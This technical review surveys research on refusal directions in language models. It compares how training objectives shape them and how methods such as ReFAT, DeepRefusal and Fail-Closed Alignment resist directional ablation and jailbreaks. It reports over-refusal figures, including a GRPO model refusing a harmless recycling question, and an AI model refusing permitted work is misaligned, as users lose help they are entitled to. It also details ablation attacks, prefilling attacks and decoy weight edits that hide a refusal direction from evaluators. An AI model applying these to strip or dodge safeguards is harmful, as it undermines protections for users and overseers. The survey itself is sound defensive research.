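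The objectives differed mainly in how strongly they separated activations for safe and unsafe inputs. These activations formed two clusters, which were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. But raising the learning rate also moved the clusters apart, so a stronger objective may have much the same effect as more training.

The two clusters had very different shapes. The researchers computed each cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how its activations vary around their average. The largest singular value made up 62% of the sum of the singular values for unsafe inputs and 12% for safe ones. Because the singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, these shares correspond to stable ranks of 1/0.62 = 1.6 and 1/0.12 = 8.3.

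These stable ranks leave out the shared shift from safe to unsafe inputs because the covariance measures variation around each cluster's own average. Unsafe inputs therefore also differ from one another mostly along one direction. This would happen if safety training moved them all in the same direction but by different amounts, since movements of 2, 4 and 6 along one axis create variation only along that axis.

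However, Jain and colleagues trained the model to answer every unsafe input with the same token, called the null token, to imitate the repetitive refusals of real models. By Labunets's lemma, the refusal targets have a stable rank of 1 under all three objectives. The safe inputs kept their varied outputs, so the gap between 1.6 and 8.3 may reflect how uniform the answers were rather than whether the inputs were safe. Training the model to give the null token for an arbitrary group of safe inputs would show whether uniform answers are enough to produce such a gap.

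The researchers also found separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This supports the clustering result but provides no evidence about the objectives, because those models went through much more than one kind of safety training.

### What a preference loss changes at the first token

SFT and DPO should have similar effects. In Labunets's derivation, SFT on a refusal that starts with token r pushes the final activation along w_r − Wp, where w_r is that token's vector and Wp is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities p.

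DPO compares the refusal with a rejected answer to the same prompt. At the first token, the model makes the same predictions p for both answers, so the two Wp terms cancel. If the rejected answer starts with token l, the push is proportional to

w_r − w_l.

If the model is nearly certain to start a harmful answer with "Sure", and the rejected answer also starts with "Sure", then Wp nearly equals w_l, and SFT and DPO push the activation in nearly the same direction. The size of the push can still differ, because DPO's push shrinks as training makes the refusal more likely relative to the rejected answer.

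If every refusal starts with "I", every push includes the same movement toward "I", so the stable rank of the pushes stays below 2 no matter how many different words start the rejected answers. The stable rank also stayed below 2 when the refusals varied but all moved the model away from "I".

The calculation covers only the first token, so preference training could still have different effects later in the answer. Pan and colleagues found more directions after DPO than after SFT, but their two runs also used different data.

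### Three training methods on the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods in full-sized language models. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, so none of the models had been through an earlier round of safety fine-tuning. They trained each one in three ways:

- **SFT** used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
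- **Reasoning-augmented SFT** used the same data with added chains of reasoning about whether each request was safe.
- **ORPO** combines the SFT loss with a penalty that pushes the model to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. It needs pairs of answers, so the researchers looked up the 4,000 safety prompts in the full BeaverTails dataset, which gave them 11,179 training examples.

Neither comparison with SFT isolates the effect of the training objective. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as ordinary SFT and differs only in the text of the answers. ORPO uses a different loss but also different data, which apparently included none of the 16,000 ordinary prompts.

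The researchers tested the models on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and on harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
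| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak in all three models. A larger share of safety data might explain this if it had simply made the models refuse more of everything. But the ORPO models refused fewer harmless prompts than the SFT models did, so the extra safety data is probably not the whole explanation. (The over-refusal figures come from a search for stock phrases, which misses refusals in other words.)

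### Where the refusal directions point

Nguyen and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at each layer of each model as a difference in means, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The directions from the three methods differed from the base model's and from one another. Noise explains little of the difference between methods, because estimates from resampled prompts mostly had cosine similarities above 0.9.

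In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In the late layers of Gemma, for example, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Changing the loss, even with partly different data, changed the direction less than adding reasoning to the answers did, which suggests that the content of the answers affects the direction more than the loss does.

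Part of the difference may come from the response format. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the Gemma and Qwen models begin their answers to harmful and harmless prompts with the same start-of-reasoning marker. As with extended refusals, directions taken just before the answer could therefore differ from an SFT model's even if both models eventually refuse in the same way.

The strength of the refusal direction at each layer also differed between training methods. Nguyen and colleagues measured this strength as the length of the difference in means divided by the average length of the activations. After SFT and ORPO, it peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen, then declined. After reasoning-augmented SFT, it rose gradually through both networks. In Gemma, however, the strength after ORPO kept rising in the late layers.

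Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning distributes refusal instead of concentrating it. Their measurements support the claim that refusal is distributed across layers, but not that it is distributed across directions. Many layers can write to the same direction, and computing one difference in means per layer can't reveal a second direction.

### Which components produce refusal

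Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible for refusal. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the output of one component with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for a refusal token fell. A score of 1 means the preference fell to its level on the harmless prompt, and 0 means it did not change. A negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal.

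In all three models, the late layers had the largest effects with every training method, but the important components within those layers varied. In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 stood out after SFT, with a score of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, with a score of 0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

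In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both produced similar scores for all the components tested, from 0.24 to 0.47. Nguyen and colleagues call this encoding redundant, and count spread-out refusal among three desirable properties that no single method achieved together. But if other components could compensate when one fails, patching any single component should have little effect, and each patch removed roughly a quarter to a half of the preference for refusal. The scores look more like contributions to a shared total, and all the components could be writing to the same direction.

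Of these experiments, steering away from refusal came closest to testing functional redundancy. In the Gemma ORPO model, it reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the Qwen SFT model, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

The Gemma result could mean that ORPO gave the model a second way to refuse harmful requests. A simpler possibility is that harmful prompts were far beyond the model's threshold for refusal and harmless ones only just beyond it, so a push of fixed size affected only the harmless ones. Ablation would help distinguish the two, because it removes the component along the direction, however large it is.

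### Training with disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training is a larger change to the objective. During training, an adversary adds a disturbance δ to the model's activations, choosing the δ that most increases the loss while keeping its length within a fixed limit ε. The model learns to give the right answer despite the disturbance. Because the disturbances can point in any direction, this training might spread refusal over more directions.

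Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected this too, but found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. They compared the ordinary chat model with two versions trained further to withstand disturbances, one at the fourth layer and the other in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer.

For each model, they subtracted the activations for 100 harmless prompts from those for 100 harmful ones, pair by pair, and measured how much of the variance in the differences each singular component explained. They also ablated the difference in means at layer 14 and counted how many of 520 harmful prompts the model still refused.

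| Model | First component | Second component | Refused after ablating its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Trained with disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Trained with disturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 17% |

The first two components together explain about 74% of the variance after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the ordinary model, so Abbas and colleagues describe the new encoding as more concentrated. However, most of the increase is in the second component, which became four times as prominent, while the number of minor directions fell. If the percentages are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is one divided by the first share, which gives 1.9 for the latent-trained model, 2.0 for the ordinary one and 2.3 for the embedding-trained one. By that measure, latent adversarial training made the encoding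 only slightly more concentrated.

The ablation results are also less clear than they seem. The difference between 17% and 20% is within sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 14% to 20% and from 17% to 24%. The 38% for the embedding-trained model is a real difference, but it may reflect a poor estimate of the direction. Abbas and colleagues also tested each model with directions taken from the others:

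| Model tested | Refused after ablating the ordinary model's direction | Refused after ablating the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with disturbed embeddings | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained with disturbed activations | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The embedding-trained model refused 38% of prompts after its own refusal direction was removed, but only 14% after the latent-trained model's direction was removed instead. Removing one direction was thus enough to disable most of its refusals, but the difference in means from its own activations missed much of that direction. When the same direction was removed from all three models, the latent-trained model refused most often. Latent adversarial training may have made refusal slightly more robust while also making its direction easier to estimate.

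A small example suggests why this training might favor few directions. Suppose a model refuses when either of two coordinates exceeds 2, and a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5). The shortest disturbance that stops the refusal moves the activation to (2, 2), a distance of 4.2. If the model instead puts the same activation length into one coordinate, the activation is (7.1, 0), and the shortest disturbance that stops the refusal has length 5.1. Using one coordinate therefore makes the refusal harder to stop with a small disturbance, even though ablating that coordinate stops it completely.

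Ablation is a large disturbance, changing the activation by 7.1 in the example. If the adversary is limited to much smaller disturbances, the model never encounters anything similar to ablation during training, so training does little to produce a backup.

The experiment also covers only one model, which had already learned to refuse before the adversarial training started. The results therefore show how this training modifies an existing refusal mechanism, which may differ from the mechanism it would produce in a base model.

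### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so no dataset determines how its refusals start, though they may become uniform anyway. Nguyen and colleagues left out this kind of training because the changing answers and rewards would have confounded their comparison.

Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" 20% of the time, "Sorry" 5% of the time and "Sure" 75% of the time. Both refusals earn a reward of 1, and "Sure" earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a basic policy-gradient method, the score of each opening changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

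| Opening | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| "Sure" | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.19 |

The two refusals are equally good, but "I" gains four times as much because the model already uses it four times as often. Repeated updates widen the gap. A reward that doesn't depend on wording can therefore make refusals uniform even if the training data isn't, unless something else in the objective preserves variety.

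Several studies compare online reinforcement learning with other methods, but none counts refusal directions. The closest is *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen 2.5 base models on a dataset of compliant answers and refusals, then measured how well the activations separate safe prompts from harmful ones. It used the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. In the 7B model, the distance was 2.48 before training. It rose to 4.62 with GRPO, an online method, and to 5.77 with DPO, 5.99 with KTO and 8.53 with BCO, which all learn from fixed answers.

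The methods that learn from fixed answers differ more from one another than GRPO differs from DPO, so online training does not seem to be the main source of variation. The comparison is also not fully matched, because the other methods learned directly from the example answers, while GRPO learned from a reward model trained on general human preferences. GRPO sometimes led to indiscriminate refusal, and one 1.5B model refused even to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Greater separation between two groups doesn't imply more directions, because the groups can move further apart along a single line.

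The training data also affects how strongly a model separates safe from harmful prompts. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that common alignment methods can all be understood as estimating how much good and bad answers differ. They also find that training on pairs of compliant answers and refusals produces stronger separation than training on ordinary preference data.

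*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) used more closely matched conditions. It compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with and without written reasoning, starting from a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 chat model and using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. Reinforcement learning with reasoning separated jailbreak prompts from harmless but risky-looking ones by the widest margin. However, the paper measured this margin after compressing the activations to two dimensions with UMAP, a visualization method that does not reliably preserve distances. Because the number of dimensions was fixed in advance, the result cannot show how many the model uses.

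Studies of ordinary preferences also find that the training objective affects activations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models with six objectives. GRPO and KTO made it easier for a linear probe to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the models, and PPO and SimPO changed little. The effects did not follow the division between online and offline methods, since GRPO and PPO are both online but had different effects. The preference labels were based on the general quality of answers, and the researchers did not test whether the models used the information the probes detected.

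One result suggests that reinforcement learning compresses activations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed a Tulu model based on Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The effective rank of its activations, an estimate of how many directions they occupy, fell steadily during reinforcement learning, unlike in the two earlier stages. This result covers the model's activations in general, and refusal may not follow the same pattern. In the OLMo 2 models that Labunets studied, the refusal direction was present after SFT and changed little in the later stages.

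### Objectives that do not reward a backup

Models trained with different objectives have differed in where the refusal direction points, how strongly it appears, and which components produce it. No experiment with these objectives has shown that a second direction keeps a model refusing once the first is removed. The training data usually changed along with the objective, so even the observed differences are hard to attribute to the objective alone.

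This is not strong evidence against Coalson and Hong's explanation, because SFT, DPO, ORPO, unlearning and GRPO score only the outputs of an intact model and so don't reward learning a backup. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model, but only slightly. Testing their explanation requires an objective that penalizes the model when it stops refusing after losing a direction.

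## Training a model to refuse through several independent directions

Since 2024, several teams have trained models by removing a refusal direction from the activations before computing the loss, so a model that depends on that direction alone to refuse has a high loss.

### Training with one direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned three chat models with a method they call ReFAT. Their data paired 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and about as many harmless requests with helpful answers. With probability p, they removed the difference in means at every layer while the model processed a harmful request. The loss on a refusal is therefore

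−p · log P(refusal | direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | activations intact).

The direction was estimated again every four steps because training changes the activations. Each model was also trained with p = 0, which changes the loss but keeps the same refusal data. The table shows the attack success rate after ablation.

| Model | Before training | Same refusals, p = 0 | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
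| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

This tests the effect of the training objective better than comparing SFT with ORPO or DPO, because in those comparisons the data usually changed too. Extra refusal training helped Gemma considerably and Llama hardly at all, but removing the direction during training helped every model much more.

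Ablating the direction also changed the form of the answers. The trained Llama model opened one reply with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before declining. The ablated direction may still control how an answer opens, while something else produces the refusal a few words later.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a variant called DeepRefusal. They estimated one direction before training and kept it fixed. During training they picked each layer with probability 0.5, and each token within a picked layer with the same probability, so they removed the direction at about a quarter of all positions. They also trained the model to refuse when given the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. After training, ablating a newly estimated direction in Llama 3 8B gave an attack success rate of 0.2%, compared with 92.5% before training. Training on the same data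 without removing the direction left the rate at 77.7%.

### Moving refusal or duplicating it

A model can learn to refuse without one direction by switching to another, which leaves it as fragile as before. Suppose a model refuses when either of two coordinates exceeds 2. Harmless requests are at (0, 0), and harmful ones start at (5, 0). Training with the first axis removed could lead to either of these results:

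| Activation for a harmful request | First axis ablated | Second axis ablated |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | Refuses | Complies |
| (5, 5) | Refuses | Refuses |

Both models have the same loss, whether or not the first axis is removed, so training does not favor the model with a backup. Testing only the direction used in training can't tell them apart either.

Some of the DeepRefusal models seem to fit the pattern in the first row of the table. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the original direction gave an attack success rate of 0%, while ablating a direction estimated from the trained model gave 36.9%. In a version of Llama 3 8B for which Xie and colleagues lowered both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.3, the rates were 11.1% and 73.5%, so refusal had mostly moved to the new direction.

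Estimating the direction repeatedly during training, as ReFAT does, should prevent such a move, but only if the estimates are good. When Xie and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, ablation still gave a rate of 75.8%. They reported that the new estimates were unstable and often failed the ablation and steering tests. Removing a direction that the model does not use does not train it to learn a backup.

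ReFAT also did poorly in an independent comparison. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with ReFAT, using its published settings, and scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After ablation, the average score was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it.

### Removing all earlier directions

Coalson and Hong try to rule out such moves by never giving a removed direction back. Their method, Fail-Closed Alignment, takes its name from safety systems that default to denial when a part fails. It starts from a chat model that already refuses and repeats three steps ten times:

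1. Find a refusal direction in the current model, starting from the difference in means and improving it with the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the activations for harmful requests, at every layer and token.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests under this removal, while keeping its answers to harmless requests the same.

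The second step has to remove the directions jointly, because subtracting them one after another can reintroduce a component along an earlier one. For example, if r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (5, 5, 1), subtracting the component along r₁ leaves (0, 5, 1). Subtracting the component along r₂ from that leaves (−2.4, 1.8, 1), which again has a component along r₁. Coalson and Hong therefore compute perpendicular directions that span the same space and subtract the components along all of them, which leaves (0, 0, 1) in this example.

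In round k, the safety loss for a harmful request x with refusal y is

L_safe = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎; r₁, …, r_k removed).

This is the ordinary SFT loss, computed without the k directions. A second term applies to harmless requests, for which nothing is removed:

L_util = Σₜ KL(P₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎)).

Here P₀ is the original model's prediction for the next token and P is the current model's. Keeping P close to P₀ discourages the model from passing the safety test by refusing everything. The total loss is L_safe + λ · L_util, with λ set to 1.

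The safety loss does not directly train the model to keep its old refusal routes, because it is never computed on harmful requests with those directions present. A route may still persist because later training does little to change it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the routes accumulate or replace one another.

Coalson and Hong had each original model write its own 5,000 refusals, so the wording was no more varied than usual. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, the method was less effective with refusals written by another model. If the method does produce redundancy, varied wording is not necessary for it, which is relevant to the rival explanation that uniform refusals cause compactness.

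### The comparison on Llama 3 8B

To test the effect of joint removal, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama 3 8B with the same procedure, except that each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could reuse older ones. They then ablated each model's ten directions cumulatively (first r₁, then r₁ and r₂, and so on) and tested both models on 200 harmful requests.

| Directions removed in each training round | Attack success, none ablated | Attack success, all ten ablated |
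|---|---|---|
| The newest and all earlier ones | 0% | 1% |
| Only the newest | 0% | 97% |

Steering alone would not have revealed most of this difference. In each model, five of the ten directions, each added on its own, lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80%. Three directions lowered it below 10% in the jointly trained model, compared with one in the other model. Both models therefore had several directions that could cause refusal, but only the jointly trained model kept refusing without them.

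In the other model, the attack success rate rose steadily as the researchers ablated more directions, which suggests that the directions' effects were additive rather than redundant.

The 1% figure is less conclusive than it looks. The jointly trained model had practiced refusing without these directions, and the other had never practiced without more than one at a time. The test therefore partly measures whether each model can do what it was trained to do. (The harmful requests were new, but the directions were not.)

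Ablating all ten directions also removed little more than ablating the first five would have. On harmful requests, r₁ to r₅ had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The similarities for r₆ to r₁₀ were close to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear operations that a search for directions can't detect.

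If the model still refuses after all ten directions are removed, something outside them must be producing the refusal. It could be a single new direction that has replaced the old ones, as in the model at (0, 5).

### Searching the trained models again

Coalson and Hong tested this possibility in an appendix. For each of four trained models, they estimated a new difference in means and ran a new gradient search, then ablated the two directions separately. They did the same for models trained with other methods. The table gives the higher of the two attack success rates.

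| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 66.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 6.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% | 42.5% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0% | 51.5% | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5% | 37.5% | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 1.5% | 17.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

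This is better evidence than the removal of the ten training directions. In three of the four models, neither method found a direction whose ablation disabled refusal. In the fourth, Llama 3 8B, which is the model in the main comparison, ablating the difference in means had no effect, but the gradient search found a direction whose ablation gave a rate of 17%. That is far below the original 93%, but it is a weakness that ablating the ten training directions had not revealed.

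Two methods in the other rows never remove a refusal direction, yet they did slightly better than Fail-Closed Alignment on Llama 3 8B. Either these methods also produce some redundancy, or the searches fail for other reasons. The result for harmful openings may not be stable, since Xie and colleagues measured 77.7% after training the same model with a similar method. Fail-Closed Alignment's main advantage is its consistency across models.

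Ablating the difference in means removes the whole difference between the two groups' averages only at the layer and token where the direction was estimated, so it can have no effect on refusal. Suppose harmful requests have the activation (5, 0) at one layer and (0, 5) at a later one, and the model refuses if the first coordinate exceeds 2 at the first of these layers or the second coordinate exceeds 2 at the later one. Ablating the diagonal at both layers leaves (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), so the model still refuses. No other single direction works either, because removing more of one signal removes less of the other. This model has a real backup, although ablating both axes would disable it.

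Rates could also be low without a backup if different requests depended on different directions, as in the earlier example with four refusal openings. That might explain the 17% for Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong say they cannot fully explain why their method works.

The researchers checked whether the old routes persist. In the final versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, four to six of the ten directions each still lowered compliance below 80% when added alone. Seven or eight were significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, although some of those differences must be very small. Training therefore seems to have added new routes without replacing all the old ones. As with any steering test, some of these directions could overlap with a shared switch.

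Tests on individual neurons showed a similar pattern. Coalson and Hong silenced neurons that seemed important for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, the attack success rate reached at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. In the trained models, general accuracy fell by about 19% before any model reached that attack success rate. Training may have increased the number of neurons that can produce refusal, or it may have made refusal share more neurons with other abilities.

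### Resistance to jailbreaks

Jailbreak prompts do not change activations directly, so testing with them does not depend on how researchers estimate a direction. Coalson and Hong tested five chat models with six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they optimized separately against every trained model. The average attack success rate fell from about 28% before training to 1.6% after it, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for the four other methods. The trained models still complied with most harmless requests, so the KL term seems to have worked as intended.

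Latent adversarial training came closest, at 2.1%, and the difference of 0.44 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Yet ablating one direction disabled about half of the refusals in two of the models trained this way. A model can therefore resist these jailbreaks about as well without functional redundancy, so the 1.6% alone is not evidence of several independent routes.

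Coalson and Hong measured how strongly r₁ to r₅ appeared inside Llama 3 8B with and without a jailbreak. One kind of jailbreak weakened all five by 10% to 15%. Two others weakened r₁ and r₂ by 53% to 58%, and r₃ to r₅ by 25% to 45%. These jailbreaks therefore weakened all five directions but left a substantial signal in each, which is a more accurate description than the researchers' conclusion that no jailbreak suppresses every direction at once. The five routes to refusal are also not fully independent in practice, since one prompt can weaken them all.

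On Gemma 2 2B, removing only the newest direction in each round led to about five times as many successful jailbreaks as removing all of them. This comparison is fairer than the one with ten ablated directions because neither version had trained on the jailbreaks. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round, and further rounds helped little.

Several independent refusal directions can still share a weakness. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, the trained Llama 3 8B continued with harmful text for 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, compared with at most 5.5% for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. Llama's directions may all act mainly on how an answer begins, in which case having several does little once the answer is under way.

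### Hiding a direction is different from adding one

A model can also keep refusing after ablation because researchers estimated the refusal direction incorrectly. Two methods from 2026 are designed to cause this error by editing a finished model's weights. They do not try to build another mechanism for refusal.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a strong signal that appears on harmful requests but is perpendicular to the refusal direction. A simplified example shows how this can distort a difference in means. Suppose one layer determines refusal, and the model refuses when the first coordinate there exceeds 3. Harmful requests are at (5, 0) in that layer and harmless ones are at (0, 0). At another layer, a decoy moves harmful requests to (5, 20), so the difference in means there points mostly along the second axis. Ablating that direction at the layer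 that determines refusal moves harmful requests only to (4.7, −1.2), so the model still refuses, even though refusal depends on the first axis alone.

In Llama 3 8B, the decoy reduced the attack success rate after standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. The model would appear as redundant as one trained with Fail-Closed Alignment if judged by that number alone.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the refusal signal with random vectors and adjusts later layers to compensate. This raised Llama 3 8B's refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8. Truong tested only one form of ablation and acknowledges that the method makes the direction harder to locate but does not strengthen it. Brugere and colleagues later found that Qwen 2.5 7B produced very little harmful output after the same edit and ablation, but only 54% of its responses were coherent. A low attack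 success rate can therefore also occur because the model no longer writes coherently.

Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP, which is harder to classify. It fine-tunes a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means, while a separate loss term preserves refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the average harm score after ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, with nearly all responses still coherent. The researchers infer that refusal must depend on something that ablating the estimated direction doesn't remove. That could be several directions, a nonlinear feature or a single direction that the difference in means no longer reveals. They did not run a new gradient search on the trained models, which might have found such a single direction.

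Repeatedly estimating and removing refusal directions can help show whether a model has one hidden direction or several independent ones. If a decoy hides a single direction, refusal should fail once an estimate finds it, whereas several independent directions should sustain refusal until most of them are removed. Muhamed and colleagues ran a test of this general kind on Llama 3 8B. Every defense they tested weakened, and the highest attack success rates against the four they compared most closely ranged from 58% to 75%, including 60% for ReFAT and 65% for their own decoys. They did not test Fail-Closed Alignment. Coalson and Hong ablated up to ten directions together, but all of those came from training, and their new searches removed only one direction at a time. It is still unknown how many newly estimated directions their models can lose before refusal fails.

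### What one counterexample can refute

The trained Gemma 2 9B suggests that gradient training does not inevitably make refusal depend on a single direction. It was produced from an ordinary chat model by gradient descent on refusals in that model's own words. Before this training, ablating one direction gave an attack success rate of 60%. Afterward, neither search found a direction that disabled any refusals, though both could have missed one.

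The result also supports the view that the training objective matters. If it does, a new objective should produce working redundancy even with the same data, and the control experiments for ReFAT, DeepRefusal and Fail-Closed Alignment all support this. Under the explanations based on refusal wording, an inherited concept of harm and a yes-or-no decision, little should have changed. Those explanations may still account for why ordinary training produces a single direction.

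When Coalson and Hong suppressed only the newest direction, the model did not develop a complete backup, perhaps because it could reuse earlier directions. It developed one only when they suppressed every known direction in every round. Low-dimensional encoding may therefore still be inevitable in the weaker sense that gradient training returns to a compact solution whenever the objective permits it.

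Refusal was still low-dimensional after this training. Only about five of the ten directions in Llama 3 8B were clearly active, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a single point of failure is avoidable than that a low-dimensional encoding is.

These teams all started from models that had already learned to refuse rather than from base models, so they have not shown whether redundancy could form during the first round of safety training. Coalson and Hong also left out reasoning models, which they suspect may refuse through different mechanisms.

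## What redundancy costs in capability and interpretability

Ten refusal directions take up little of a model's activation space. In Llama 3 8B, they account for 0.24% of the 4,096 dimensions. But this percentage reflects the loss to the model only if those directions were previously unused, and they probably were not.

### Interference between features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this entangles the directions for refusal and ethical reasoning with unrelated concepts. A new refusal direction would then overlap slightly with many features the model already uses.

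Small overlaps between feature directions can add up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 100 features in random directions are active at once, each with strength 1, their combined projection onto a refusal direction is typically about √100/64 = 0.16. With 1,000 active features, it is about 0.49. A harmless request can therefore produce some refusal signal, and the model needs a threshold high enough that this signal doesn't trigger a refusal.

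Redundancy gives a model more ways to refuse harmless requests by mistake. Suppose a model refuses whenever any of ten routes responds, and each route responds by mistake to 1% of harmless requests. The model refuses 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of harmless requests if the mistakes are independent, but only 1% if all ten routes make the same mistakes. Higher thresholds would prevent some mistakes, but each route would then catch fewer harmful requests when the others fail. On this reasoning, redundancy should increase over-refusal more than it reduces general knowledge.

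The loss of capability also depends on which directions the training uses. Coalson and Hong repeated their training of Gemma 2 2B with directions found by difference in means instead of gradient search. With the same number of rounds, general accuracy was 5.1% lower. They suspect that the difference-in-means directions overlap with harmless concepts, which the training then disrupts.

### Measured costs of Fail-Closed Alignment

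Coalson and Hong tested six chat models before and after Fail-Closed Alignment, which trains a model to refuse without its known refusal directions. General accuracy is an average over six benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and basic science. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10. XSTest compliance is the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that the model answers. (One XSTest request asks where to buy a can of Coke.)

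| Model | General accuracy | MT-Bench | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5% → 57.9% | 6.0 → 5.5 | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% → 61.0% | 6.4 → 6.1 | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.2% → 60.3% | 6.8 → 6.4 | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.5% → 67.1% | 6.8 → 6.5 | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.4% → 68.0% | 7.0 → 7.1 | 94% → 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 66.7% → 66.7% | 6.9 → 6.8 | 94% → 100% |

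Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model, while over-refusal rose far more, as the interference argument predicts. The additional refusals were mostly of risky-looking requests, since all six models still answered more than 96% of ordinary ones.

The XSTest figures are imprecise because the test used only 50 requests, each worth two percentage points. The drop in Llama 3 8B is three requests and could be chance, but the drop in Gemma 2 9B is 12. The models were also trained on helpful answers to 200 other XSTest requests, so they might refuse more often on unfamiliar kinds of borderline requests.

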